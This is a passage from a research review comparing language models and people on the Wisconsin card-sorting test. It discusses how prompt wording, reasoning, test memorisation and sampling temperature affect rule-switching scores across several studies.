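| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.8 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o | 4.6 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*. They gave 102 cards to six open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families, using 30 variations of the prompt. The models got between 27 and 44 per cent right, against an estimated 77 per cent for people. Choosing one of the three rules at random for each card would get at least 33 per cent right. Accuracy did not improve as a model saw more cards under the same rule.

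Differences in the prompts explain most of the disagreement. de Langis and colleagues told the models to reply with only the number of an option. Under a similar restriction, Hao and colleagues' models completed less than one rule on average. Models in both studies therefore sorted badly when they answered immediately, and only Hao and colleagues tested models that reasoned first. Model generation may also have contributed, since the two studies used different models, but it can't explain why GPT-4o completed 4.6 rules in one condition and 0.3 in another.

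Naming the rules in advance can't explain the main difference either, because both prompts revealed that the rule was colour, shape or number. But Hao and colleagues also told the models that the rules would never combine these features. Without that sentence, Gemini's average fell from 4.8 to 2.6, while Claude's fell only to 4.7. The original prompt that de Langis and colleagues print has a mistake that could have confused any model. Its example of sorting by count matches two yellow triangles with four green ones, which is a match by shape.

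de Langis and colleagues ruled out written reasoning deliberately. They argue that people do these tasks quickly, with little conscious thought, so a model that reasons at length is not a fair comparison. But a person can keep the thought "it must be shape now" in mind from one card to the next. A model that may write only a digit leaves no such note for itself, so the restriction may remove something people normally rely on.

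*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 120 people on a reworded version of the test. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro made more correct matches than people did, while DeepSeek-R1 equalled them. Those four models made more perseverative errors than other errors, while people did the opposite.

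A perfect sorter could also produce that error pattern, so the pattern alone doesn't show rigidity. The sorter must make one error with the old rule to detect an unannounced change. If the three rules give different answers for every card, it then has two rules left to choose from and picks the wrong one half the time. On average, it would make two perseverative errors for every error of another kind. Leaving out the first error after each change would give a better measure of perseveration.

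### Newer models on the same cards

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested ten more recent models, all with reasoning switched on. The rule changed after five correct matches in a row. The score for each rule is five divided by the number of cards needed to reach that point, so making one error after each change would give a score of 0.83. The harder version added background colour as a fourth possible rule. The table shows scores for six of the models and the average for 11 people, who took the test both with and without a record of their earlier choices.

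| Sorter | Text, three rules | Text, four rules | Images, three rules | Images, four rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| GLM 4.5V | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| People with a record | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
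| People without a record | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

People who had a record are the fairer comparison, because the models could always see theirs. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored close to these people in every version of the test. Their scores leave little room for improvement, so the test is largely no longer useful for ranking the strongest models.

Even with reasoning, Qwen3-VL-235B often followed rules that feedback had already excluded. On the text version with three rules, it did so on 73 per cent of the cards where this error was possible, while GPT-5 never made the error. Grok 4.1 Fast sorted as well as people when it read descriptions of the cards but failed when it saw pictures of them, so a low score can come from misreading the cards as well as from inflexibility.

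### Inferring the rule from the conversation

A model that reasons in writing can solve the card test by elimination. Suppose it matches by colour correctly ten times, and then a colour match is wrong. It can conclude that colour has stopped working and try shape on the next card. If shape fails too, only number is left. All the evidence is in the conversation, so the model does not have to change its weights or choose at random.

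This kind of inference can still look like fast learning from outside. Li and colleagues fitted the sequential-learning model of human card sorting to their data and found that most of the language models had higher rates for both reward and punishment than people. Those rates describe how quickly the choices changed, even though the networks' connections stayed the same. Fast changes in an animal's choices may not reflect a higher learning rate either, since Razmi and Nassar's network also seemed to learn faster after a surprise although its learning rate was fixed.

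Having the full history also creates a difficulty, because successes from before the change still favour the old rule unless the model discounts them. This may partly explain why accuracy fell over the session in all six models that de Langis and colleagues tested. Conversation length alone is a less likely cause, since they found no such decline in a memory task with 168 questions after the opening message.

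Writing down the current rule might help with this. Haznitrama and colleagues automatically gave models notes on which rules they had recently tried and whether each had worked. The notes tended to improve sorting, most clearly for images with four rules, but even that gain was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052).

A stored history should also make it easier to return to an old rule, as in the models where surprise activates a separate context. Results from tool-using agents seem to fit this prediction. In Ye's test, MiMo sent 82 per cent of its look-up calls to the working group when A came back, but only 17 per cent when C was new. However, MiMo often kept using A after it had stopped working, and an agent that never gave up A will seem quick to return to it. The comparison is therefore informative only for agents that had switched to B.

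### Separating inference from knowledge of the test

The Wisconsin test dates from the 1940s, and language models' training data probably includes descriptions of it. A model might have learned from these that the rule is colour, shape or number, and that it usually changes after ten correct matches. The prompt used by Haznitrama and colleagues also names the test, lists the possible features and includes an instruction to keep to the same one until a match is wrong. In one of their transcripts, a model's output states that after an error the rule often moves to the number of symbols. That expectation may come from training rather than from feedback during the test.

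Hao and colleagues tried to rule out memorisation by having models sort alien planetary systems, instead of the usual cards, by type of orbit, atmosphere and number of moons. The results closely resembled those for the cards, with high scores after written reasoning and poor ones without it, so the models did not depend on having seen the cards before. But the new task kept the same logic, with three features and the same schedule of changes, so a model could still have recognised the puzzle.

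Varying how long each rule lasts would be a stronger check. If a rule sometimes lasted for 25 cards, a model relying on knowledge of the standard version might abandon it after the tenth correct match, while one relying on feedback would keep using it. The prompt should leave out the name of the test and the list of possible rules, and some rules should be ones the standard test never uses. Occasional false feedback would show whether the model can distinguish misleading feedback from a real rule change.

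A model could pass all of this just by being good at searching through rules. To test set-shifting in the sense used for mice, researchers would also need to compare intradimensional and extradimensional shifts, which none of the four card-sorting studies does.

The tool test doesn't use the familiar cards, and its agents rarely seemed to recognize it as a test. Ye searched their written reasoning and found explicit mentions of a test, benchmark or experiment in none of 35,095 passages from DeepSeek and 37 of 44,240 from MiMo. But the models' training data will have included plenty about unreliable software, so they could have learned from it to try an alternative when a service fails. This makes it more surprising that some of them never did.

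### Learning when to be random

Language models have a setting like β called sampling temperature, which determines how randomly the model picks the next piece of text. A higher temperature corresponds to a lower β. Temperature does not seem to affect card sorting much. Li and colleagues ran GPT-4o at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 and found qualitatively the same behaviour, even though a temperature of 0 removes nearly all randomness.

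Two methods from 2026, IntroLLM and TAMPO, let a language model learn its own sampling temperature. They resemble Doya's proposal that a learner should adjust its own settings, since they adapt exploration to the problem. But neither method was designed to detect a contingency change, and a model could learn to explore more on hard problems without learning to respond when a rule stops working.

Raising the temperature would also be a slow way to find a new rule. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model matches by colour with a probability of 99 per cent and by shape with a probability of 1 per cent. Doubling the temperature raises the chance of shape to 9 per cent, so the model would try it about once in 11 cards. A model that used the feedback to infer that the rule had changed could try shape on the next card. To find out whether a learned temperature helps, researchers could change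 a rule without warning, check whether the temperature rises after the first failure, and test whether holding it constant slows the shift.
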